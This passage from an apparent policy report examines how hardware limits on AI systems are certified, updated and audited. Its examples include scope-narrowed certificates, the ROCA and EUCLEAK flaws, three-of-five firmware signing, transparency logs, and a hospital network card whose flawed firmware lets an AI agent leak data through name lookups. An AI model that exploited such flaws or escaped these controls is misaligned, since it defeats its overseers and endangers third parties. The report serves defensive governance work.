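Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera whose certification report assumes that attackers can't connect a malicious device to the camera's local network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the network connection, which is an obvious way to attack a network camera. Janovsky and colleagues also mention anecdotal evidence that some vendors deliberately narrow the scope of the evaluation instead of fixing possible flaws.

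The certificate for Infineon's TPM is narrow too. PCs use the chip to protect keys, among other things, but the 2025 evaluation covered only the function that installs new firmware. In 2023, identical hardware and firmware held a certificate against the full protection profile for TPMs. In its report, BSI attributes the reduced scope to "recently acquired new knowledge". A newer Infineon TPM, which BSI (2026) certified against the full profile, has the same assurance level, EAL4 with the same two additions, so a buyer who compared only the levels would not see the difference in scope.

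BSI's report states the reduced scope plainly. The narrow certificate is sensible because it lets owners of the older chips rely on the certified function to install newer firmware, for which BSI has issued a full certificate. However, a buyer may read only the level and the expiry date and miss the reduced scope.

A protection profile written by someone other than the vendor would prevent the watchdog trick. Hospitals, insurers and security specialists could write one that counts an agent in full control of the server as a threat, puts every port inside the boundary and lists lookups as traffic to block. Under the American rule of "exact conformance", a vendor's security target must match every requirement in the profile, with choices only where the profile allows them. A card that forwards lookups would then fail, even if it checked signatures well.

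A protection profile works only if buyers insist on it, because a vendor can get a certificate without one. The front page of the Infineon certificate, for example, lists protection profile conformance as "None". Buyers should also check who wrote the profile. Most are collaborative, according to Janovsky and colleagues, but a single vendor can write one.

### How certified products have fared

Janovsky and colleagues, at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, built a tool called sec-certs to find out how often certified products have known vulnerabilities. The tool downloaded the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and compared product names, vendors and version numbers with the US National Vulnerability Database. When two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

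The tool found at least one vulnerability for 88 active certificates and 274 archived ones, or about 7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the tool could match only 684 certificates to any product in the vulnerability database. More than half of those had a vulnerability, but that figure probably exaggerates the problem, since products often enter such a database because somebody has found a flaw in them. The database includes hardly any smartcards.

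About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. This doesn't prove that the laboratories missed them, because a vendor may have fixed a flaw without changing the version number that the tool compared. The most common weaknesses, such as writing past the end of allotted memory, were much the same as those in open-source software.

The researchers also tested whether products that were evaluated more deeply had fewer or milder flaws. They excluded smartcards and used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (the more of one, the less of the other) through 0 (no relationship) to +1.

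| Compared with | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Depth of vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Depth of independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |

Products with deeper evaluations had somewhat less severe vulnerabilities but nearly as many of them. The researchers call the relationship with severity strong, though correlations of about −0.3 leave most of the variation unexplained. The deeper evaluation may also not be the cause, because vendors who pay for one may simply build better products.

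### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Two flaws have been found in Infineon's cryptographic software, which is widely used in certified chips. The first, ROCA, became public in 2017. The software generated RSA keys, which are commonly used for encryption and signatures, in a way that left a statistical pattern in the public key. An attacker could use this pattern to work out the secret key. In 2012, BSI had certified chips that contained the faulty library, so the flaw had gone unnoticed for about five years.

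Estonia's identity cards used the same library on a chip platform that the French authorities had certified in 2013. In June 2017 an Austrian company warned other EU countries in a confidential memo, which named two affected products and the company that had assembled them but did not mention Infineon. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards.

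Certificates often refer to one another, for example when a smartcard contains a certified chip, and sec-certs can follow these references. It linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to them. But even following references wouldn't have automatically connected the products in the memo to the Estonian cards, which used a different chip. An expert would first have had to realise that both used the same library.

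The security researcher Thomas Roche discovered the second flaw, EUCLEAK, which became public in September 2024. heise online's *EUCLEAK* explains that one step in producing a signature took a slightly different time depending on secret values. Somebody with physical access to the device, expensive equipment and enough skill could measure the differences, recover the secret key and clone the device. The best-known affected product was the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, calls the leak "long-standing". In the TPM described above, it went unnoticed for at least three years, because Infineon's manual for the oldest affected firmware dates from February 2021.

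Because the attack needs physical access, it is a more serious threat to a built-in limit than to an ordinary user whose device stays in a pocket. The attacker may own the device that carries the limit, and could use the extracted key to forge its attestations.

BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected firmware. One covers the newer firmware to which BSI directed owners of the older TPM in its 2025 report. EUCLEAK is therefore very probably the "new knowledge" that led to the reduced scope, although the report doesn't name it. BSI also concluded that the German identity card was not vulnerable, and was still analysing other products when heise online asked.

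Buyers had to work this out for themselves. The description of another new certificate, reproduced on the sec-certs website, says only that the firmware includes "optimizations and bugfixes". The TPM can report a code that shows whether its firmware is certified, but the code can't show that a certificate now covers only firmware updates. An attestation that a chip is "certified" should therefore identify the certificate, so that the verifier can look up its current scope.

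### The case for certification

Defenders of certification can reply that these statistics count only the failures. A flaw that a laboratory finds before release never reaches a vulnerability database, and the laboratory's detailed report stays confidential. Patel's examples of what evaluators catch include a device that silently accepts an outdated protocol it supposedly rejects, and one that accepts a deliberately broken certificate. If the vendor lists the product's software components honestly, the search for known flaws also reliably finds outdated libraries and simple mistakes.

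This is a good argument, but outsiders can't tell how large the benefit is. The sec-certs data include no similar uncertified products for comparison. Vendors also don't have to fix every fault. A vendor can sometimes delete the false claim from the security target instead, which makes the certificate accurate without improving the product. Laboratories could settle much of the question by publishing, without naming products, how many faults they find and how many the vendors repair. Janovsky and colleagues make the related proposal that laboratories automate some of their tests and publish the results so that others can repeat the tests.

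Certification also leaves a public record that can help identify other products that share a flaw. Researchers who found a flaw in Google's Titan security key spent between half a day and a day searching certificates for similar products. With sec-certs, a tool for analysing security certificates, the search took 15 minutes and found 15 more certificates for products that might be affected. A regulator would need a similar way to search if someone found a flaw in a root of trust that several makers had built into their AI chips.

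### Certificates for AI hardware

The certified hardware closest to a built-in limit is the root of trust. These examples show how much the certified functions differ.

| Product | Assurance level | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Older Infineon TPM (2025) | EAL4+ | Installing new firmware |
| Newer Infineon TPMs (2026) | EAL4+ | The functions in the TPM protection profile |
| Infineon security chip (2025) | EAL6+ | The functions in a profile for security chips, with additions |

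The last of these, which BSI (2025) certified until September 2030, was examined in the most depth. None of the three certificates covers a restriction on an AI system. A certified TPM could provide good evidence of which software a server started, but its certificate wouldn't cover the server's network card or GPU.

AI accelerators and the cards that serve them also have roots of trust. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) compares those in NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, Google's TPU v5p accelerator and Microsoft's Azure Boost system. A device's root of trust may not be certified, and a certificate for the root of trust wouldn't cover a compute cap enforced elsewhere on the chip. A buyer should look up the exact model and firmware version in the public list of certificates and read the security target.

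The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make outside assessment compulsory for some of this hardware. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers of most digital products to design them securely, fix vulnerabilities during a support period and report those that attackers are exploiting. The reporting duty is set to start in September 2026 and most of the others in December 2027. Makers may assess ordinary products themselves, but tamper-resistant processors need an outside assessment, and an EUCC certificate is one way to provide it.

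The Act aims to protect products and their users from attack. It doesn't require an accelerator card to limit what an AI system does, so a card could probably comply and still forward an agent's name lookups, unless its maker had claimed it would block them.

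## Who can change the limit after certification

The certificate for the hospital's network card would list firmware 7c1e. A year later, the card may run different firmware and trust different keys, and the certificate would cover neither. The hospital can also edit its list of approved hosts every day without affecting the certificate, because the draft security target excludes a badly chosen list. An outsider who relies on the limit therefore needs to know who can still change it, and whether they can do so alone.

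### Powers that remain after the sale

| Power | Who normally holds it | What misuse could do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing firmware | The vendor | Install code that ignores the limit, or leave a known flaw unrepaired |
| Editing the rules | The operator, here the hospital | Approve a host that should be blocked, or cut off one that billing needs |
| Issuing licences, on chips that need them | A regulator or another authoriser | Shut down a lawful user, or license a prohibited training run |
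| Revoking device keys | The vendor, or whoever keeps the list of genuine devices | Make a genuine device fail attestation, or keep accepting a key that somebody has extracted |
| Enabling debug access | The vendor, and sometimes the operator | Read keys out of the chip, or change its memory while it runs |

Firmware signing matters most, because new firmware can usually override the other controls. The hospital gains little from protecting its list if the vendor can sign firmware that doesn't use it.

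Debug access is easier to overlook. Engineers use a debug connection to pause a chip and inspect its contents. Vendors usually lock the connection before sale, but may keep a way to unlock it so they can examine faulty chips that customers return. Anyone else who can unlock it may be able to bypass the firmware's signature check.

Whoever controls the device keys can also gain control over who may use the hardware. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, guarantee processors look up one another's public keys in a table, which the manufacturer would typically provide. Deleting a chip from the table would cut it off from the others. For devices that several countries rely on, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that anyone can compare the tables.

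It is easier to target one user with licences than with general rules, because the authoriser can refuse to renew that user's licence. Petrie and colleagues want authorities to be able to prove how they have used this power. A licence is itself proof that an authority issued it, but it is harder to prove that an authority has not issued one.

### Fixed and updatable limits

One way to remove these powers is to build the limit permanently into the silicon. Petrie does this with the public key in his licence-checking security blocks, so nobody can replace the key after manufacture. But if a thief copies the matching secret key, nobody can make the chips reject the thief's licences. A quantum computer that could break the signature method would cause the same problem. Petrie proposes using a mix of blocks, including some without cryptography. This would help, but the designers have to choose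 all the blocks before manufacture.

A fixed rule can also become unsuitable without an attack. The insurer will eventually change its network addresses, and a fixed compute cap would soon be out of date. An updatable limit can be adapted to such changes and repaired by its maker, but whoever signs the updates can also weaken it.

A designer could use antifuses to build a limit that can only get stricter after certification. An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and that a high voltage closes permanently. Petrie and Aarne consider using antifuses to disable a chip after tampering. Suppose instead that a chip may join a group of up to 256 chips, and that each closed antifuse halves that maximum. Closing four of them reduces it to 16, and nobody can raise it again, even if the reduction was a mistake.

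Petrie and colleagues also propose "binding commitments", in which an owner accepts a set of rules for a fixed period and can't cancel them early. Other parties can verify the commitment. If owners also promise to renew well before the period ends, a missed renewal gives everyone else some warning before the rules expire.

For most limits, it seems best to make the circuit that checks who has approved a change unchangeable and leave the rest updatable. Whoever holds the signing keys can then change the limit.

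### Three signatures out of five

Suppose that the card installs new firmware only if three of five parties have signed it. The five are the vendor, the hospital, the insurer, the testing laboratory and a health regulator. An update would work as follows:

1. The vendor gives the other parties the new firmware and its source code.
2. Each party that approves signs the firmware's hash with its own secret key.
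3. The card checks the signatures against the five public keys it stores, and installs the firmware if at least three are valid.

Any three of the five parties can change the firmware, and there are ten possible groups of three. Any three can also block a change by refusing to sign, because that leaves only two signatures. In a scheme that requires k signatures out of n, a thief needs k keys to change the firmware, and n − k + 1 refusals or lost keys are enough to block every change. Requiring all five signatures would make theft very difficult, but a single lost key would prevent any further repair.

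The vendor, hospital and insurer could together loosen the limit against the wishes of the laboratory and the regulator. The parties could prevent this by requiring at least one of the three signatures to come from the laboratory or the regulator. The table shows what different groups could do under each scheme.

| Group acting together | Any three of five | Three, including the laboratory or regulator |
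|---|---|---|
| Vendor and hospital | Neither change nor block | Neither change nor block |
| Laboratory and regulator | Neither change nor block | Block |
| Vendor, hospital and insurer | Change or block | Block |
| Vendor, hospital and laboratory | Change or block | Change or block |

The extra condition gives the laboratory and regulator a joint veto over changes, including repairs, but it helps only if they act independently. If the vendor can pressure the laboratory, for instance, the vendor and laboratory together need only one more signature to change the limit.

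If the code is secret, the vendor can also prevent a repair by not writing one, because the others can sign only firmware that somebody has written. The table leaves out this advantage.

The parties also need a rule for replacing signatories. If three signatures are enough to change the five stored keys, any three parties can expel the other two and then do as they like. Changing the keys should therefore take four signatures. The scheme should also cover debug access, which the vendor could otherwise use to bypass the signature requirements.

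*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to agreements between states, with devices that accept new firmware or rules only if they are signed by all, or a large fraction, of the participants.

### When a signatory refuses an urgent repair

Suppose somebody discovers that firmware 7c1e lets name lookups through, and the vendor writes a repaired version, b93d. Under the basic three-of-five scheme, b93d can still be installed if one or two parties refuse to approve it. If three refuse, perhaps because they suspect that b93d contains a back door, the card keeps running firmware with a publicly known flaw.

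If updates are compulsory and a guarantee processor blocks any chip that misses one, parties who can block every update can also shut down the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device whose rules have expired could instead fall back on a simple, restrictive set of "baseline" rules. This would limit the power of those who refuse to sign, but it wouldn't help if the flaw were in the code that enforces the baseline. The hospital would then have to disconnect the agent and do its billing some other way.

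The parties could agree in advance on an emergency procedure. Two signatures might be enough to install a repair for 14 days, after which the card would block all traffic unless a third party had signed. Two dishonest parties could still weaken the limit for those two weeks, so each further use of the procedure should require a third party's approval.

Some changes need less protection. The card can check that a new list of hosts only removes entries, so one signature could be enough for that kind of change. A malicious removal might interrupt billing, but it wouldn't let any data out. The card can't check firmware updates this way, because it has no general way to tell a repair from a back door.

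### A public log of firmware releases

An honest majority can't object to a release it doesn't know about. If the vendor alone signs firmware, it could make a special version for one hospital and leave everyone else's cards unchanged. A firmware transparency log makes such a version much harder to hide. The log is a public list that anyone can check a release against, and its operator can add entries but can't alter or delete them unnoticed.

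The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. Changing any entry would change this final hash. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the card recalculates the final one. The proof for a log of a million releases contains only about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million, so the vendor can send it with the update. The card rejects firmware that arrives without a proof.

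People who save the final hash each day can ask the operator to prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. A dishonest operator might still show the card one log and the public another. To prevent this, several independent witnesses can compare what they see and sign the final hash, and the card can require their signatures.

The log can't stop a bad release, and readers can learn very little from a hash alone. The vendor should publish the source code with each entry and make the build reproducible, so that reviewers can check what changed. The hospital could log its rule changes too, but publish only their hashes if the list is confidential.

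### Preventing a return to old firmware

The signatures on the old firmware, 7c1e, are still valid after the vendor releases b93d. An administrator who wanted to get data out through name lookups could reinstall 7c1e, which would also be in the public log.

To prevent this, each release carries a version number that the signatures cover, and the card stores the lowest number it will accept. Installing b93d raises the minimum, after which the card rejects 7c1e. If the card keeps the minimum in antifuses, even its owner can't lower it. A card that closed one antifuse per update and was updated every three months would use only 40 in ten years.

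Petrie notes that writing to antifuses depends on an external high-voltage source. An attacker might disable that source, which would leave the stored minimum unchanged. The card's signed report should therefore include the minimum, so that the insurer can see whether the card would still accept 7c1e.

This protection also prevents the hospital from going back to an older version if b93d turns out to be faulty. The vendor could reissue the old code with a higher version number, but that would need three signatures, like any other release.

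### When certificates expire

An expiry date forces somebody to look at the product again. Full validations under FIPS 140-3 last five years. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* also describes interim validations, which last two years and involve less checking by NIST. (CMVP is the programme that issues the validations.)

A card works exactly as before after its certificate expires, so expiry has an effect only if somebody acts on it, for example if an insurer stops accepting connections from the card. Petrie and colleagues suggest a stronger form of expiry for rules, in which the device itself stops or returns to its baseline when its rules expire. This prevents a bad rule from lasting indefinitely, but it gives whoever renews the rules much the same power as a licensing authority.

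A certificate can also become unreliable before it expires because attacks improve. Under EUCC, a laboratory can reassess an unchanged product against current attacks. If the product fails, the certifier should withdraw the certificate and may issue another with a different scope, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025).

### How EUCC treats patches

When a vendor changes a product certified under EUCC, the certifier decides whether the change is minor or major. A minor change needs only a maintenance report, while a major change needs a new evaluation, in which the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply. The December 2025 amendment gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. Several minor changes can also count as major if their combined effect on security is significant.

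A vendor can speed this up by having its patching process certified along with the product. The laboratory then checks in advance that the update mechanism works as the vendor claims. The European Commission's consolidated rules (2025) set out what happens to later patches.

| What the patch changes | What the vendor must do within five working days | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
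| Only functions outside the certified part | Report the patch to the certifier | It stays the same |
| A minor detail that the process already allows for | Submit the patch to the laboratory | The certifier decides whether to issue a new version |
| A confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Submit the patch for re-evaluation, but may install it meanwhile | The certifier reviews it after the laboratory reports |

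A major change that fixes a less serious, previously undetected vulnerability doesn't qualify for this procedure and goes through an ordinary review.

The lookup flaw would probably count as critical because it defeats one of the card's main security functions, so the vendor could install b93d while the laboratory was still examining it. This is sensible for a repair, but it would also let a dishonest vendor install weaker firmware before anyone outside had checked it. The certified process gives evidence about how patches reach the card, but the laboratory can't evaluate patches that haven't been written. Three-of-five signing would add a check before installation.

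### FIPS 140-3 and its queue

NIST's manual lists twelve kinds of FIPS 140-3 submission. They range from corrected contact details to a completely new product, and one is for publicly listed vulnerabilities. For any revalidation, an accredited laboratory has to confirm that the vendor made no other changes, even accidental ones. If a change fits no revalidation category, the product needs full testing as a new module.

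Under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, NIST encouraged repairs by waiving its fee for patches to listed vulnerabilities, according to atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*. The certificate kept its original expiry date after a patch. If more than 30% of the security-relevant parts changed, the vendor had to start certification again.

After the laboratory finishes, the submission waits for NIST. Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process in late September 2025 and only seven validations issued in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years. NIST planned to reduce the wait to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate the queue by mid-2026.

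The list had 244 entries on 24 July 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and sec-certs recorded 217 on 10 August. These totals include modules that NIST was already reviewing, so they don't show how long a new submission would wait.

An Intel module had spent at least 341 days on the Modules in Process list by May 2026, including 250 days waiting for its review to begin (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*). Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, expected a module submitted on 19 May to be validated before the end of the year, a wait of up to seven and a half months. An undated estimate in ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* put the wait for a review at nearly two years, which now looks too high. None of these figures is specific to urgent repairs, which may move faster.

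NIST acknowledges that it has struggled to keep up with faster software releases, and is testing ways to automate its reviews. If a guarantee processor got new firmware every three months, a 341-day wait would mean three more releases before the first was certified, so a device that installed every update on time would never run certified firmware.

### Certified code or repaired code

Until the new certificate arrives, the hospital can run either 7c1e, which is certified but has a known flaw, or b93d, which fixes the flaw but is not yet certified. If the card has rollback protection, the hospital cannot return to 7c1e after installing b93d.

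The hospital should normally install b93d. A laboratory certified 7c1e after finding no way past the card, and somebody has since found one. But b93d could contain a new flaw, and a vendor that wanted to weaken the limit could call its change an urgent repair. So before the hospital installs it, the laboratory or another signatory should compare the two versions' source code and confirm that the difference is small and does what the vendor claims.

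The insurer also has to accept the repaired firmware. If it keeps accepting only the hash 7c1e, the repaired card will fail attestation and billing will stop. If its contract requires "certified firmware" without exception, the hospital has a reason to leave the flaw in place. The contract could instead let a repaired version run for a fixed period, such as 90 days, once three parties have signed it and it appears in the public log. The insurer would then add b93d to its accepted hashes and remove 7c1e. If certification took longer than the fixed period, the parties would have to review the evidence again before extending it.

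## Who should certify, and what keeps a certifier independent

Giving the laboratory and the regulator a joint veto over firmware updates protects the hospital only if both act independently of the vendor. The original certificate protects the hospital only under the same condition. The vendor normally chooses and pays the laboratory, while the hospital and the insurer, who will rely on the certificate, have no say in either.

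Besides independence, a certifier needs the expertise to understand the chip, access to the design and the finished hardware, and the capacity to finish its evaluation before the product is obsolete. Liability also matters, because a certifier that loses nothing when its certificate proves wrong has less reason to be careful.

### Six candidates

The table compares six candidates on these points. The entries describe typical cases.

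| Candidate | Competence | Access | Independence | Liability | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Highest | Complete | None | May have to pay for a faulty product | Ample |
| A customer | High at a cloud company, low at a hospital | Whatever the contract grants | Independent of the maker, but may be the party the limit restricts | Bears its own losses | Usually small |
| A private auditor | Better on models and management than on chips | Whatever the client allows, unless a law requires more | The client chooses and pays it | Depends on its contract and the courts | Few qualified firms |
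| An accredited laboratory | High for familiar kinds of test | Wide, but confidential | The vendor pays, and an accreditor supervises | Can lose its accreditation | Months or years per product |
| A state institute | High on AI, variable on chips | By agreement | Takes no fee, but may need the company's goodwill | Little | Small |
| A public regulator | Often lower than the industry's | Can demand it by law | Takes orders from no vendor, but faces political pressure | Answers to courts and the legislature | Small, with queues |

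The maker knows the most about the hardware but has the least reason to report a fault. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, neither the maker nor a customer can certify, though both can make useful checks. How far to trust a customer's checks depends on whether the customer wants the limit to work. The hospital wants its card to block unlisted hosts, so it would probably test the card honestly, but a developer that buys chips with a compute cap might prefer a cap that doesn't work.

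A state institute doesn't need the vendor's money but may still need its cooperation. Ansari notes that Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release by agreement with their developers, because no law obliges them to take part. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but its fear of discouraging future invitations still influenced how it drafted its report. A regulator can insist on access but may have too few staff for the work, as NIST's long queue of cryptographic modules shows.

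The certification of Infineon's TPM combined two of these candidates. A private laboratory ran the tests, and a public body made the decision. This arrangement lets the public body handle more products with the same staff and prevents a laboratory from approving a product alone. But the vendor still pays the laboratory, which raises the question of how much that affects what the laboratory reports.

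### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year field experiment that changed this market. It covered 473 plants, about half of which, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed several things:

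1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat a sample of the readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Duflo and colleagues found that, under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

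The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The plants also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would take a plant from being dirtier than half of the plants to being dirtier than about 42% of them. This improvement is modest, but it required no change to the pollution limits.

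Because plants were assigned to the new arrangement at random, pre-existing differences between them are very unlikely to explain the result. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, since the same plants got all of them. A regulator that copied only the central pool might therefore get a smaller effect.

Back-checks should transfer well to tests with a definite result. A second laboratory can send the same name lookups through the hospital's card and see whether any get out. If it repeats a random 20% of the first laboratory's tests, and the first laboratory invented ten results, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one. Judgements are harder to back-check because two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a threat model is complete, so a disagreement wouldn't prove that either had been careless.

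Random assignment also needs a large pool of auditors. Many firms can measure smoke from a chimney, but few can examine a guarantee processor. A vendor also may not want to show a secret design to a randomly chosen auditor. The regulator could let each vendor reject one auditor, for example one that also works for a competitor.

The Gujarat experiment doesn't address who should decide what a chip is tested for. The factories couldn't choose their pollution limit, but a chip vendor can write a security target that leaves out name lookups. Changing how auditors are paid makes their reports more accurate, but someone other than the vendor still has to decide what they check.

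### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a manufacturer's own employees to do certification work on the agency's behalf, which goes further than letting the manufacturer pay an outside assessor. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017.

Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

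A review by aviation authorities from several countries reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked. Information about it was scattered across documents, so the FAA couldn't independently assess whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The reviewers also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who acted for the FAA.

A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. The committee blamed both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight, and regarded the employees' double role as a conflict of interest.

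The argument for delegation is still serious. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Manufacturers' engineers usually understand an aircraft better than anyone the government could hire, and flying became extremely safe while the FAA relied on them. An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary supported keeping the system.

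Delegation is much riskier for an unfamiliar function than for a routine one. A regulator can reasonably let Boeing's staff confirm that a familiar type of seat belt meets a known standard, but it needs its own engineers to decide whether new software is dangerous enough to need closer review. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees.

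For the hospital's card, this would let the vendor's employees run three million connection attempts under supervision. Outsiders would decide what to test and examine anything unusual, such as the ten seconds after a restart when the card might forward everything. Nearly every part of a guarantee processor is unusual, so outsiders could delegate little to the vendor at first.

Boeing also had stronger incentives than a chip vendor would have. The crashes were impossible to hide and cost the company billions of dollars. If an AI agent got past a faulty card and attacked someone else's computers, investigators might never trace the damage to the card. Its vendor would then have less to fear from an undeserved certificate.

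### How independent the assessor should be

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, bases the required level of independence on what could go wrong. An "independent person" must not have worked on the system. An "independent department" must also be separate from the department that did the work, and an "independent organisation" must have separate management and resources.

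| Worst consequence of failure | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | An independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | An independent person or department |
| Several deaths | An independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | An independent organisation |

In the two middle rows, the more independent assessor is needed if the technology is new, the design is complex or people lack experience with similar systems. All three conditions currently apply to built-in limits on AI.

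This is a sensible way to ration scarce assessors. If the hospital's agent could do nothing worse than send a wrong bill, an assessor from elsewhere in the vendor's company might be adequate. If the same card also kept an agent away from drug pumps, the assessor should be outside the vendor's control. A compute cap meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks belongs in the bottom row.

However, even the level of independence required in the bottom row may be too low for a built-in limit. The standard allows a company to use part of itself as the "independent organisation" if that part has separate management and resources. That can work when everyone trusts the company to want a safe product. But a foreign government that suspected the company of weakening the limit on purpose would still see this as the company checking itself.

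### Four levels of AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Its AI assurance levels (AALs) describe how confident readers can be in an auditor's conclusions, which at the higher levels concern the whole company, whereas the Common Criteria's assurance levels describe how closely a laboratory examined one product.

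| Level | Typical length | Evidence about computing hardware | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's word | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Records of how the company allocated its chips | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed accounts of computation, backed by cryptography | Several million dollars a year |
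| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Attestation by the hardware, and destructive tests on samples | Several million dollars a year |

Audits at the lower two levels are better at finding mistakes than deception. An AAL-1 auditor tests one system and accepts most of what the company says without checking it. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one in use, but could still miss an undisclosed training run.

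At AAL-3, the auditor can examine anything in the company and should detect a large hidden run, but would still miss tampering in the hardware's supply chain. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical outsider wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. At AAL-4, which is meant for that outsider, several audit teams, selected independently of one another, would make unannounced inspections and attack the verification equipment. Informers could also earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power.

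AAL-4 would therefore combine much of the work of checking a built-in limit, from signed reports to the dissection of sample chips. Neither AAL-4 nor AAL-3, the level below it, is feasible yet. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain. The dates look optimistic, because both levels would use cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and three months later Ansari found no working prototype of such proof.

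Higher AALs demand more of both the auditor and the company. At AAL-1, the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, it also needs accreditation, income from more than one client and a waiting period before its staff can move between auditing and industry. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor, as in Gujarat.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that already assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit if companies had to buy more audits. Their case for auditing therefore needs careful checking, but they are open about what each level would miss,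 which makes the scale itself more credible.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. The law, SB 315, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California and New York have similar safety laws that do not require audits. A federal standard could replace the Illinois rules only if it required audits at least as rigorous.

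The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, and then take place every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

- The auditor must have shown competence, including experience of working with experts in the safety of such models.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on condition of a particular result.
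- The auditor must see all the material it reasonably needs. The developer can insist that it reads this on the premises, and can forbid it to take notes or copies.
- The report must describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departure from the law.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The ban on payment by results prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor that wants the same client next year still has a reason to be lenient. A developer can also afford the fines, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company with only $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

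The standard an auditor applies matters as much as who pays the auditor. Each large developer must publish a safety framework, and DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as a check of compliance with the part of the law on these frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it more broadly, as covering the developer's internal controls and its obligations under the Act. Either way, the state lists the topics the framework must address, but the developer writes most of the commitments.

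Cooley (2026) lists the topics that a developer's framework must address, including how the company protects the weights of unreleased models, but none of them is a limit enforced by hardware. The auditor would have grounds to ask for proof of such a limit only if the framework promised one, for example by saying that the developer's chips would stop any training run above a certain size.

It is also unclear who will do the audits. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state's House of Representatives, was satisfied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could carry them out. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of auditors at first, because accountants may not understand AI safety, and AI researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence that the law demands.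 An audit of a chip would also need expertise in chips, which neither group usually has.

### California regulates the auditors

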